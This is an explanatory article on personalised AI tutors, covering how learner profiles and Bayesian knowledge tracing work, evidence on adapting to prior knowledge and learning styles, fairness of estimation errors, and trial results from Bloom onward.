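# Personalised AI tutors: how they adapt to learner profiles, whether that improves learning, and the harms of profiling and error

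## How a tutoring program builds and uses a learner profile

A personalised tutor is a computer program that teaches one student at a time and uses information about that student to adapt what it teaches or how it teaches it. Schools have used such programs since the 1980s, mostly for mathematics and programming. Large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to prompts, have made new tutors far cheaper to build. These programs are appealing because a good human tutor notices what a pupil has misunderstood and chooses the next question accordingly, but most schools cannot afford a tutor for every pupil. It is unclear how much of a tutor's benefit comes from knowing the student and how much comes from practice with quick feedback. A program that acts on a stored description of a student can also do harm when the description is wrong,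 or when the program is wrong about the subject.

A learner profile is the stored information that a tutoring program uses to adapt to a student. It may contain past answers, estimated skills, misconceptions, habits, interests or demographic labels. An intelligent tutoring system is the kind of tutoring program that developers built before large language models (LLMs), with problems and hints that people wrote and a model of the student's skills. In an AI tutor, an LLM writes the replies. A pedagogical agent is an on-screen character, animated or conversational, that teaches or coaches, and it may run on either kind of software.

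Much of the field grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University, where the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues began building tutors for geometry proofs and LISP programming in the early 1980s. They wanted to test a cognitive theory that a skill such as solving equations consists of many small rules, each linking a goal to an action. Their tutors used such rules to solve each exercise step by step and flagged any student step that departed from them. Albert Corbett and Anderson added a running estimate of the probability that the student had learned each rule. Their programming tutor, which they evaluated in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (1992), tracked several hundred rules. The best-known descendant, the Cognitive Tutor for algebra, was used in 75 American schools by 1999.

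These earlier tutors were slow to build. A Cognitive Tutor could take hundreds of hours of design for one hour of instruction, and AutoTutor, which taught through typed conversation, also needed hand-written rules for its feedback. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that a developer can now get a fluent conversational tutor from a single prompt. Khan Academy's Khanmigo reaches millions of students. Google's Gemini has a tutoring mode called Guided Learning, and Ghahramani (2026) reports a test of it with 1,763 secondary students in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*.

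The Cognitive Tutor could not run without a model of the student, but an LLM tutor can, so it has a learner profile only if someone adds one. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of LLM tutoring, of which 20 modelled the learner explicitly.

### What a profile can hold and what a tutor can change

The oldest and most common content of a learner profile is a record of answers and what the program infers from them about skills. Sometimes the program infers a single number. Maths-Whizz, a program for primary schools, calculates a "maths age" for each pupil and gives teachers a profile of strengths and weaknesses, according to the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools. More often, a program estimates each skill separately. A profile may also name particular misconceptions. If it records that a pupil adds the denominators, and not only that the pupil is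 weak at fractions, the tutor can choose what to explain as well as which topic to work on.

The program also logs every click, so it can record that a student rushes or keeps asking for hints until the answer appears, a habit researchers call gaming the system. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of lecture notes on modelling students, lists studies in which estimates of carelessness, computed from tutoring logs, predicted later test scores, college enrolment and students' jobs several years later. Because homework logs can help predict such outcomes, they are more sensitive than they may seem.

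The program usually learns a student's interests by asking, and may then give a student who likes football word problems about football. Demographic and disability labels (year group, gender, first language, a diagnosis of dyslexia) usually come from the school's records or from something the student types. Good work on the exercises doesn't change these labels, which matters a good deal for the harm they can cause. The program updates its estimate of skill each time the student answers a question, so a mistaken estimate has some chance of being corrected.

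A tutor can use the profile to choose the next problem, which is called problem sequencing, and to decide how much practice to give on a skill before moving on. Within a problem, it can vary the hint, the explanation and the tone, from the difficulty of the vocabulary to the amount of praise. Intelligent tutoring systems mostly varied the problems and the pace, because their explanations were written by hand and limited in number. An AI tutor can reword anything, so the profile can affect every sentence the student sees. The LLM doesn't have to make every choice, though. In a system that Chung and colleagues ran in Taipei high schools, an LLM held the conversation while a separate algorithm picked the problems.

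### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing means estimating, from a student's answers, the probability that the student has mastered each skill. Most later work starts from the version in Corbett and Anderson's *Knowledge tracing* (1994). The method became known as Bayesian knowledge tracing, *pyBKT* (2021) explains, because its formulas agree with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Corbett and Anderson had not presented it as an application of the theorem. The method is still among the most widely used models of students, according to *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026).

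The model treats a skill as something that a student either has or lacks. Nobody can observe which, so the program keeps a probability of mastery, L, and needs four numbers for each skill:

- the prior, which is the value of L before the student has answered anything;
- the learning rate, T, the chance that a student who lacks the skill picks it up at any one problem;
- the guess rate, G, the chance that a student who lacks the skill answers correctly anyway;
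- the slip rate, S, the chance that a student who has the skill gets the answer wrong.

Each answer then sets off a calculation in two steps. In the first, the program revises L in the light of the answer. Call the result K. If the answer was right,

K = L(1 − S) / (L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G)

The top line is the chance that the student knows the skill and did not slip. The bottom line adds the other way of getting a right answer, which is not knowing and guessing well. If the answer was wrong,

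K = LS / (LS + (1 − L)(1 − G))

where the top line is now the chance that the student knows the skill and slipped. In the second step, the program allows for the possibility that the student has just learned something from the problem and its feedback:

new L = K + (1 − K)T

Suppose a skill has a prior of 0.3, a guess rate of 0.2, a slip rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.15, and the tutor moves a student on once L reaches 0.95, a common threshold. The student gets the first problem right. The numerator is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the lucky-guess term is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so K is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. Learning adds 0.34 × 0.15, which brings L to 0.71. The student then gets two more problems right, and the tutor updates L in the same way after each.

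| Answer | L before | K, after the evidence | L, after allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, right | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Second, right | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Third, right | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

After the third answer, the tutor moves on to another skill. If the student had got the third problem wrong, L would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.68, lower than after the first right answer, and the student would have needed two more right answers to pass the threshold. The model also predicts the chance of a right answer on the next problem, L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G, which is 0.41 at the start of this example and 0.89 at the end. Researchers judge a set of parameters by how well these predictions match students' later answers, because they cannot observe mastery directly.

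Very little of this is personal, because the four numbers belong to the skill and are the same for everyone. Two students with the same run of right and wrong answers get the same estimate, even if they differ in other ways. The profile here is a student's score history put through a formula, so it is easy to inspect, but the estimate depends on the formula's assumptions. If students guess correctly 40% of the time, for example because the wrong options are easy to rule out, three right answers should bring L only to 0.91, and a tutor that assumes 20% will move them on too soon.

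*KT Learning Lab 1* explains that the classical version counts only the first attempt at each problem and treats a request for help as a wrong answer. In the example above, if the student looked at a hint on the third problem, perhaps just to be sure, the estimate would drop from 0.93 to 0.68. The guess and slip rates can also cause errors. A right answer raises the estimate only if the two rates add up to less than 1. If they add up to more than 1, the program treats a right answer as evidence that the student doesn't know the skill. Modellers therefore cap both rates. Corbett and Anderson kept the guess rate below 0.3 and the slip rate below 0.1.

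The model's parameters come from fitting it to the logs of earlier students. One simulation study cited in the same notes found that 25 students with three problems each can be enough for a rough fit, as long as the learning rate is low and it is acceptable to declare mastery two or three problems early or late. A more precise fit takes about 250 students. Pradhan and colleagues warn that even then, quite different sets of parameters may fit the same answers equally well, and they argue for reporting the uncertainty in each parameter instead of a single best value.

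Later versions allow for forgetting, so the last formula becomes K(1 − F) + (1 − K)T, where F is the chance of losing a skill. Others give each problem its own guess and slip rates. Neural networks that learn from whole sequences of answers often predict better than the classical model, though the gap narrows on several datasets once the classical model allows for forgetting. Teachers also can't interpret the networks' inner workings. With any of these models, someone must first decide what counts as one skill. A program that treats all fraction problems as one skill may declare mastery after a student has only done addition, and never get to division. Adak and colleagues point out that a bad list of skills produces estimates that are internally consistent but educationally wrong.

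### From a wrong answer to a named misconception

Knowledge tracing discards which wrong answer a student gave, but a mathematics platform run by Eedi, a London company, uses that information. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the platform's library of more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. Each wrong option corresponds to a specific, common misconception. In a made-up example, a student who picks 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 has probably added the numerators and the denominators separately, while one who picks 1/6 has probably multiplied. Choosing a wrong option brings up a hint written for that error.

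The diagnosis is fast because it needs only one answer, where knowledge tracing needs several, and a teacher can check it because a person wrote down in advance what each option means. But one answer is weak evidence, since some students click at random and others reach 2/5 by a route the question's writer never thought of. Knowledge tracing allows for guesses and slips, while a simple lookup from option to misconception assigns the misconception regardless. Eedi is more confident in its own account in *Launched*, which says that a wrong choice reveals why the student went wrong. The method also needs questions with clear-cut wrong answers, which are common in mathematics. The LearnLM Team and Eedi expect less from their approach in subjects such as history and literature.

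### Putting the profile into the prompt

The software around an AI tutor usually writes the learner profile into the prompt as text, and the model generates a reply to the whole prompt. AI tutors seldom use a formula to get from profile to action. Outsiders can rarely see exactly what goes into the prompt, but the LearnLM Team and Eedi printed the full template they used in a 2025 trial of a supervised AI tutor, in which a human tutor approved, edited or rejected every message before the student saw it. The model was LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google had trained further for teaching.

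Before each reply, the platform fills in a template with the student's first name, the current quiz, the text of the question, the option the student chose, an explanation of the misconception behind that option, and a note on ability. The template also contains fixed instructions to keep messages short, ask one question at a time, address the student's misconception, and not give the answer. A good part of the profile therefore comes from the link between the wrong option and the misconception, and the model turns that profile into a conversation.

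To write the note on ability, the platform predicts the student's quiz score from earlier data and uses a table of rules to convert the prediction into a sentence of the prompt. The instruction is to help with more advanced concepts at 80% or above, check core concepts from 60%, explain them simply from 50%, and use "brief, simple language" below 50%. Another sentence depends on the year group. In the team's published example, Rose, a Year 9 student with a predicted score of 86%, has to find 2r² − 4r when r = −2 and chooses −34 instead of 16. The prompt therefore includes instructions to discuss abstract ideas and help with advanced concepts, but also to keep to a single line of friendly text about a slip with negative numbers. The template doesn't rank these instructions, so nobody can tell from it what compromise the model will produce.

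In a knowledge-tracing tutor, an estimate that is too low gives a student some extra practice, and right answers soon correct it. Here, predicting 49% when the true figure is 65% changes how the tutor speaks to the student, who can't see why. In the 2025 trial, a human could rewrite the message before it reached the student, but most AI tutors work without that check.

Designers have not settled how much to put in the prompt. The 2025 template held nothing about past sessions, and one supervising tutor regretted that the model could not greet a student it had already helped twice. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) specifies two versions of the prompt for a second trial, which Eedi's research arm registered in April 2026. One version contains only the current question, answer and misconception, while the other adds the student's past performance,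 earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum. According to The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026), the fuller version also covered work habits such as rushing.

Information about the student in the prompt may not change the tutor's replies. Adak and colleagues cite one study in which LLM tutors' replies varied little with the student's errors, where good teaching would have varied, and another in which tutors set to a given level of proficiency drifted away from it over a long conversation. A developer can test whether the description of the student affects the replies by changing it, keeping the student's work the same, and comparing the results. When researchers use this test to look for bias, it is called a profile audit.

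### How researchers measure whether it helps

A tutor that visibly adapts to students may still teach no better than one that does not. The evidence comes mostly from randomised trials, which assign students, classes or schools to conditions by chance. Suppose a school offers a tutor to 200 students and 100 take it up. If the volunteers already averaged 60 and the others 50, a 10-point gap at the end of term shows nothing about the tutor. If the 100 had been picked at random, the two groups would have started at about the same level, and a later gap too large to be explained by luck could be attributed to the tutor. Such studies are still scarce. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in school education for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* and found 20 with strong causal evidence.

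A trial that compares a tutor with ordinary lessons measures the combined effect of everything in the tutor, including the extra practice, the instant feedback, the novelty and the learner profile. To isolate the effect of the profile, researchers must give both groups the same tutor and turn off personalisation for one of them. Even then, the average result can mislead if there is a crossover interaction, where one way of teaching suits one kind of learner and a different way suits another, so that the gains and losses cancel out.

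Trials use tests with different numbers of marks, so researchers convert results into effect sizes, measured in standard deviations (SD). An effect size is the difference between the tutored and comparison groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If the tutored group averages 63, the comparison group averages 60 and the standard deviation is 15, the effect is 3 / 15, or 0.2 SD. That would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

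Finally, students do not always use the tutor a trial gives them. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned a tutor, counting the students who never used it. Suppose a trial assigns a tutor to 100 students, and 60 use it and gain 5 points each while 40 never log on and gain nothing. The intention-to-treat effect is the average over all 100, which is 3 points. In a real trial, nobody observes the 5 points directly, because students choose whether to log on and keen students tend to do well anyway. Comparing only those who log on with the whole of the other group brings back the bias that randomising was meant to remove. Low take-up is common. *Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn't Mean They'll Use Them* reports a trial in two American school districts where students were expected to use an AI reading tutor for at least an hour a week. Just over 60% of those assigned to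 it in one district, and 53% in the other, ever logged on. The 3 points is the more useful figure for a school thinking of buying a tutor, since some of its own students will not log on either.

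## Theory: when adapting to learner differences should help

Even if students use a tutor and its profile of each of them is accurate, adapting to the profile will raise scores only if the best way to teach differs from one kind of student to another. If one method is best for everybody, the developer should simply build it in.

An aptitude-treatment interaction occurs when the effect of a teaching method (the treatment) depends on some characteristic of the learner (the aptitude, which can mean prior knowledge or personality as well as talent). The psychologist Lee Cronbach called for research into these interactions in 1957, and he and Richard Snow later wrote the standard review of that research. Many such interactions are of no use to a tutor, because a method can help one group more than another and still be the better method for both. A tutor needs a crossover interaction, in which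 the method that is better for one group is worse for the other.

### What a crossover is worth

Imagine two methods that produce these average test scores:

| | Beginners | Advanced learners |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, fully worked solutions | 60 | 70 |
| Method B, problems with little help | 50 | 80 |

This is a crossover, since beginners do better with A and advanced learners with B. If 80% of the students are beginners, giving everyone A produces an average of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62, and giving everyone B produces 56. A tutor that always matched the method to the student would average 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64. A perfect profile therefore adds 2 points over giving everyone A, which requires no learner data. If the standard deviation is 15, that is 0.13 SD.

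Real profiles contain mistakes. In this example, every misplaced student loses 10 points. A beginner who gets B scores 50 instead of 60, and an advanced learner who gets A scores 70 instead of 80. If the tutor classifies a share q of the students correctly, the average is 64 − 10(1 − q), or 54 + 10q. This is higher than the 62 average of a tutor with no profile only when q is above 0.8. A tutor that classifies 70% of students correctly averages 61, and one that classifies 90% correctly averages 63.

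The break-even point equals the share of beginners because labelling every student a beginner would be right 80% of the time, and a diagnosis has to be more accurate than that to help. Profiles are therefore most useful in mixed classes. In a class split evenly between beginners and advanced learners, either method alone averages 65, perfect matching averages 70, and matching raises the average once q exceeds 0.5.

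The example also shows how a trial can make a tutor look better than it is. If the comparison group gets A or B at random, half the students get the wrong method and the average is 59. The tutor with 70% accuracy beats that by 2 points, but it would do 1 point worse than giving everyone A.

If somebody improves method B so that it scores 65 with beginners and 85 with advanced learners, while A stays at 60 and 70, B's advantage is 5 points for beginners and 15 for advanced learners. That is still an interaction, but B averages 69 when everyone gets it, and using profiles to assign methods can't improve on that because both groups score lower with A. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, describe an intermediate case, where a method helps one group and makes no difference to the other. Sorting students may then be worthwhile if the method is expensive, like an hour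 with a human tutor. If the method is a longer explanation on a screen, the developer can usually show it to everyone.

Crossovers have been hard to find. Cronbach and Snow concluded in 1977 that the early attempts had not been very successful, partly because the lessons were too short. Pashler and colleagues reviewed later experiments, most of which tested whether less able students need more structured teaching and abler students less. In one, which taught fractions to fourth-graders, the expected crossover appeared on the harder problems. In another, a two-week fractions unit with 117 pupils, ability made no difference to which method worked better. In a third, in ninth-grade social studies, the result seemed to be the opposite of what was expected. On multiple-choice questions, the abler students did best after lectures, and the less able did best after doing their own research or discussing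 public issues.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so with the same number of students its margin of error is twice that of the overall difference between two methods. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall difference therefore takes about four times as many students. A trial large enough to detect a tutor's overall benefit may be much too small to detect which students benefit most.

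### Prior knowledge

The best evidence for adapting instruction to learners concerns what they already know. Guidance that helps beginners becomes less useful, and sometimes harmful, as they learn more, a finding known as the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, reviewed experiments on this effect with more than 2,200 learners, from primary school to university.

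Kalyuga's explanation rests on the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new items at a time. Organised knowledge in long-term memory eases this limit by letting an experienced person treat many items as one. A beginner without that knowledge has to search for a solution by trial and error, which uses up working memory and leaves little for learning. A worked example removes the need for this search. An advanced learner who studies the same example has to check each line against what they already know, which also takes up working memory.

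Some of the experiments followed the same people as they improved. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller taught trainees to read electrical wiring diagrams. At first, trainees did better with explanations embedded in the diagram than with the diagram alone, by 1.67 SD on one test. After intensive training, they did better with the diagram alone, by 0.44 SD. In a coordinate geometry experiment with 42 high school students, those who knew less did better with worked examples than with problem-solving practice, by 1.20 SD, while those who knew more did better with practice, by 0.36 SD.

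These are large effects, but they come from small groups learning narrow skills, so gains over a school year would probably be smaller. More important for tutors, Kalyuga found that full reversals were less common than partial ones, in which the choice of method mattered for one group and made no significant difference to the other. If guidance helps beginners and does advanced learners no harm, a tutor can give it to everyone. The effect may also be missing from tasks with no single right procedure. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* reports that novice and advanced students gained similarly from worked examples when learning to choose treatments for patients.

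A recent experiment has enough detail for a break-even calculation. Tithi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples*, worked with 155 computer science undergraduates who were learning to write logic proofs in an intelligent tutoring system. All of them solved some problems alone. In between, one group read finished proofs, another got "guided" proofs in which they filled in missing justifications with the help of hints, and a third got "buggy" proofs with unmarked errors to find and fix. The researchers split the students in half by their pretest scores. On the final test, the average percentage of logical rules that each group applied correctly was:

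| | Lower prior knowledge | Higher prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Finished proofs | 71.8 | 74.4 |
| Guided proofs | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| Buggy proofs | 71.1 | 82.6 |

Guided proofs were best for the lower half of students and buggy proofs for the upper half, which is a crossover. Yet perfect matching would average about 80.7, compared with 79.2 for giving everyone guided proofs. Compared with guided proofs, buggy proofs raise a stronger student's score by 2.9 points on average and lower a weaker student's by 7.6. A tutor that is equally accurate with both halves therefore has to classify more than 72% of students correctly to do better than giving everyone guided proofs. Even the 2.9-point gain may be due to chance, because each of the two groups compared had only 26 students. The evidence is much clearer that buggy proofs beat finished proofs for stronger students, and that guided proofs beat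 finished proofs for weaker ones.

In *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, much the same team (Tithi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 113 students to three versions of the tutor. One picked the type of problem at random, another used knowledge tracing to choose between guided and buggy proofs, and the last used a neural network trained on earlier students' data. The two adaptive versions averaged 72.3 and 72.5 on the posttest, against 65.7 for random choice, and the size of the benefit didn't differ significantly between weaker and stronger students. The neural network chose guided proofs for 60% of the training problems and buggy ones for only 4%, yet it did as well as the version that mixed the two. Giving nearly everyone guided proofs might therefore have worked about as well, but the experiment had no such group to compare with.

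Kalyuga and Sweller faced a similar problem with an earlier algebra tutor. It briefly showed students an equation and asked for their first step. Students who knew the method skipped to a later step, and the tutor used this to decide how much guidance to give. Students whose guidance was adjusted this way gained 0.46 SD more than a comparison group whose guidance was not. But the comparison groups for these early tutors did either the tasks chosen for another student or the whole set, so the result can't show whether giving everyone one well-chosen level of guidance would have been enough.

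One practical advantage of adapting to prior knowledge is that a tutor can watch it change. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, argue that tutors built on LLMs mostly waste this advantage because their developers fix the level of help in advance, so some always withhold the answer and others always give it. Hou and Lee's own programming tutor starts by pointing to the decision the student has to make. If the student doesn't use the help, the tutor gives a more specific hint, then a contrasting case, and finally the answer to that one decision. As soon as the student uses the help, the tutor returns to the lightest level.

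This tutor needs no stored label, and a wrong guess about the student lasts only a turn or two. In a study with 131 adults, it frustrated them less than a tutor that only asked questions, and it gave away the full answer in 1 session in 16, against 1 in 6 for the question-only tutor. The study's research questions covered effort, delegation and frustration, but not what the adults could do later without help. Students often ignored the tutor's questions, so it had to judge from whatever they wrote next whether they had understood.

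### Learning styles

Many teachers and parents believe that each student has a learning style, and that students learn best when teaching matches it. Pashler and colleagues cite a review that described 71 versions of this idea. One of the best known, VARK, sorts people into visual, auditory, read/write and kinesthetic (hands-on) learners, usually with a questionnaire. Another, the Felder-Silverman model, places them on four scales, such as active to reflective.

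Pashler and colleagues set out what an experiment must do to support the claim that teaching should match a student's learning style. Researchers must divide learners into groups by style, randomly assign those in each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same test at the end. The results must then show a crossover, meaning that the best-scoring method in one group differs from the best-scoring method in another. It isn't enough for visual learners to do well with pictures, because auditory learners may do better with pictures too.

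Pashler and colleagues found one study that arguably passed. It sorted 112 gifted high school students into analytical, creative and practical thinkers, and those whose psychology course matched their strength did better on two of three kinds of assessment. However, the researchers removed outliers without giving reasons and reported only heavily processed scores. Massa and Mayer ran a better designed set of experiments, using an electronics lesson with help screens in either words or diagrams. They tried nearly 20 ways of telling verbal from visual learners, and none showed that students did better with matching screens.

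Massa and Mayer found that students who said they preferred pictures tended to choose them when they could. These preferences are real and, according to other studies, fairly stable, but they are poor guides to what helps a student learn. Pashler and colleagues added that researchers had never properly tested many versions of the theory, so it would be wrong to call them all refuted.

Later reviews pooled more studies, but their results appear to conflict. In 2018 the mini-review *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis* found no overall gain from matching teaching to learning styles. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matched teaching beat unmatched teaching by 0.31 SD, a respectable effect for education that seems to support the idea of learning styles.

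An average gain from matching instruction to learning style can appear without a crossover, in which each group learns best from a different method. Suppose visual learners score 70 with pictures and 60 with text, and verbal learners score 66 with pictures and 62 with text. Matching raises the visual learners' scores by 10 points and lowers the verbal learners' by 4, an average gain of 3 points if the groups are equal in size. But both groups score higher with pictures, so everyone in the example should get them. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger checked for a crossover and found benefits for at least two styles in only 26% of the outcome measures. Only 5 of the 21 studies met their quality standards. They concluded that the benefits of matching were too small and too infrequent to justify using it widely.

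Developers have still applied the idea to AI. *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence with Learning Style Models* (Nawarathne, Haddela and Kodagoda, 2026) reviews 41 studies, including one that used the language model GPT-4 to adapt science texts to middle school students' preferences on the Felder-Silverman scales. *Adaptive Learning Mechanisms for Learning Management Systems* (2025) lists several course platforms that adapt to a student's VARK or Felder-Silverman style, often alongside an estimate of the student's knowledge. Both reviews cover systems from the research literature, and it is unclear how many commercial tutors adapt to learning styles.

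An AI tutor makes matching much easier, because it takes only one more sentence in the prompt, such as "this student is a visual learner". That weakens the old objection about cost, but a crossover is still missing, and the label can harm the student. If a tutor stops giving a "visual learner" long texts, that student gets less practice at reading. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger also warn that students who are told they have a learning style may come to believe they can't learn any other way.

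Nawarathne and colleagues accept that learning styles lack strong evidence, and suggest that AI should offer the same content in several formats and let students choose. This is better than matching formats to learning styles because it needs no diagnosis. Students generally learn more from words with relevant pictures than from words alone, and the gain tends to be larger for students who know little about the topic. So when format matters more for one student than for another, the reason is more likely to be prior knowledge than learning style.

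### What a wrong estimate does

Even when a crossover exists, a tutor has to know which side of it a student is on. In the class with 80% beginners in the break-even example, a tutor that is right about 90% of the students raises the average score from 62 to 63. But if all its mistakes fall on beginners, one beginner in eight scores 50 instead of 60, which the average doesn't show.

Knowledge tracing can make such mistakes when one of its parameters is wrong. In the earlier example, the tutor assumes that students who lack the skill guess correctly at a rate of 0.2. The table shows its estimated probability that the student has the skill, and what the estimate would be with the correct guess rate, if that rate were really 0.4.

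| | Tutor's estimate | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After one right answer | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| After two | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| After three | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| After four | (already moved on) | 0.96 |

The tutor moves the student on after the third right answer because it now puts the probability that the student has the skill above 0.95. It estimates that about 1 in 70 students with three right answers lacks the skill, but the true figure is about 1 in 11. A fourth right answer would have been enough to bring the true probability above 0.95.

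An overestimate of a student's skill is also harder to correct than an underestimate, which further right answers soon raise. If the tutor overrates a student, it stops asking about the skill, so it collects no more evidence of its mistake. The student may then fail at the next topic because they lack the earlier skill, and the tutor may wrongly attribute the failure to the new one.

These errors affect students differently because the four parameters are the same for everyone. When Corbett and Anderson introduced knowledge tracing, they noticed that the model overestimated below-average students, who got too little practice and then did worse on the test than predicted. It underestimated above-average students, who did more exercises than necessary.

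Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, measured how unequal the treatment can be. They used simulated students because researchers can know for certain whether a simulated student has learned a skill. Slow and fast learners started with no knowledge and had the same guess and slip rates, both 0.2. They differed only in their chance of learning the skill at each problem, which was 5% for slow learners and 30% for fast ones. Doroudi and Brunskill then fitted one knowledge-tracing model to 200 students, each equally likely to be slow or fast. The fitted learning rate was 9.6%, so the model's estimate of a slow learner's chance of learning the skill at each problem was about twice the true value.

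They ran 5,000 learners of each kind through the tutor, with mastery set at 0.95, and compared this with other rules for moving students on:

| Rule for moving on | Slow learners who had not learned the skill | Fast learners who had not learned it | Average unneeded problems, slow / fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 / 5.1 |
| The correct model for each kind | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 / 3.3 |
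| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 / 9.8 |

The single model is much fairer than no adaptation. If every student did the same number of problems, shrinking the gap between slow and fast learners to the same size would require an average of about 46 unneeded problems per student. But the 5.5% figure is for one skill, and a course has many. If misses were independent across 20 skills, about 68% of slow learners would miss at least one, compared with 6% of fast learners.

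Separate models for slow and fast learners nearly close the gap here, but only because the simulated students learn a skill all at once, as knowledge tracing assumes. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated students who improve a little with each problem. Knowledge tracing then classed the skill as mastered when slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next problem right and fast learners a 60% chance. Fitting a separate model to each group left the gap just as wide, at 45% and 56%. The model has no state for a half-learned skill, so it treated many of these students' mistakes as slips. The fitted slip rate was above 0.4, so a student could keep getting problems wrong and still be classed as having mastered the skill.

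A model of gradual learning, which estimated each student's ability and speed as they worked, brought both kinds of student to about 95%. When Doroudi and Brunskill tried it on students who learn all at once, nearly everyone learned the skill, but slow learners did an average of 19 unneeded problems and fast learners about 10. Doroudi and Brunskill count an outcome as equitable when all students reach the same level of knowledge, however long it takes them, but a slow learner who does 19 extra problems for every skill might not consider that fair.

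## Trials that compare a whole tutoring system with ordinary teaching

Most trials of tutoring programs compare the whole program, including the learner profile, with students' usual lessons or revision, so they show whether a school would benefit from adopting it. For forty years, researchers have compared the results with a figure that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom published in 1984.

### Bloom's two-sigma claim

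In *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), Bloom reported experiments by two of his doctoral students at the University of Chicago, Anania and Burke. They taught schoolchildren units of about three weeks on probability and cartography, which the children had not studied before. Some children learned in an ordinary class of about 30. Others were in a class of the same size that used mastery learning, in which pupils take a short quiz, get help with whatever they missed and take another quiz. The rest had a tutor, who taught one, two or three children at a time and used the same cycle of quizzes and help.

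The average child in the mastery class scored about 1 standard deviation (SD) above the average in the ordinary class, and the average tutored child scored about 2 SD above it, which is better than 98% of the ordinary class. No school system could pay for a tutor for every child, so Bloom asked researchers to look for ways of teaching groups that worked as well as tutoring. Software developers have quoted the 2 SD figure ever since as a measure of what a good tutoring program might achieve.

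The 2 SD gain came from more than individual attention. The computer scientist Kurt VanLehn pointed out that the tutored children had to score 90% on a quiz before moving on, while the mastery class needed only 80%, so the tutored children also got more correction and practice. The final tests covered only the material taught in those few weeks, and such narrow tests tend to produce large effects. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites pooled estimates from later and larger trials, in which human tutoring raised scores by about 0.3 SD on average, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. This is still one of the largest gains from any school programme, but intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year.

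### What tutoring programs achieved before language models

VanLehn's review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (2011), compared each kind of tutoring with no tutoring. Human tutors raised scores by 0.79 SD, well short of Bloom's figure. Programs that only checked the final answer raised them by 0.31 SD, and programs that gave hints and feedback on every step of a solution raised them by 0.76 SD, about as much as human tutors. Programs that also discussed the reasoning inside each step did no better, at 0.40 SD. These averages come from different experiments, so comparisons between them are rough. Even so, the biggest difference was between feedback on answers and feedback on steps. To give feedback on a step, a program needs the student's current work but not a stored profile.

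*Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014) pooled 107 comparisons with more than 14,000 students. Students with an intelligent tutoring system scored 0.42 SD higher than those in a class taught by a teacher, 0.57 SD higher than those using other teaching software, and 0.35 SD higher than those working from textbooks or workbooks. They did about as well as students who had a human tutor or were taught in small groups.

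In *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), Kulik and Fletcher reviewed 50 controlled evaluations and found a median effect of 0.66 standard deviations. The average effect was 0.73 standard deviations on tests that researchers or teachers wrote for the evaluations, but 0.13 on standardised tests.

The same learning can produce a large effect on a local test and a small one on a standardised test. Suppose a tutor teaches linear equations and raises the share of equation problems that students get right from 50% to 65%. On a local test with 20 equation problems, students gain 3 marks, which is an effect of 0.6 SD if the standard deviation is 5 marks. A standardised test of 40 questions might include only 4 on equations, so students gain 0.6 of a mark, or 0.075 SD if the standard deviation is 8 marks. The local test is a fair measure of whether students learned the unit. The standardised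 test is closer to what a school wants to know about a year of mathematics, and is less likely to share the tutor's wording and format.

Oreopoulos and Low report that trials of mathematics practice software in ordinary schools have mostly found gains of 0.05 to 0.20 SD. In *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues (2026) tested Maths-Whizz, the program that calculates a "maths age" for each pupil, with 10,369 pupils aged about 6 to 10 in 63 English schools. Each school used the program with some randomly chosen year groups and not with others. Pupils assigned to Maths-Whizz made one month more progress on a standardised mathematics test than the others. The Education Endowment Foundation, which commissioned the trial, usually treats a month as roughly 0.05 to 0.09 SD, which puts the result within the range of earlier trials. Among children eligible for free school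 meals, the gain was two months.

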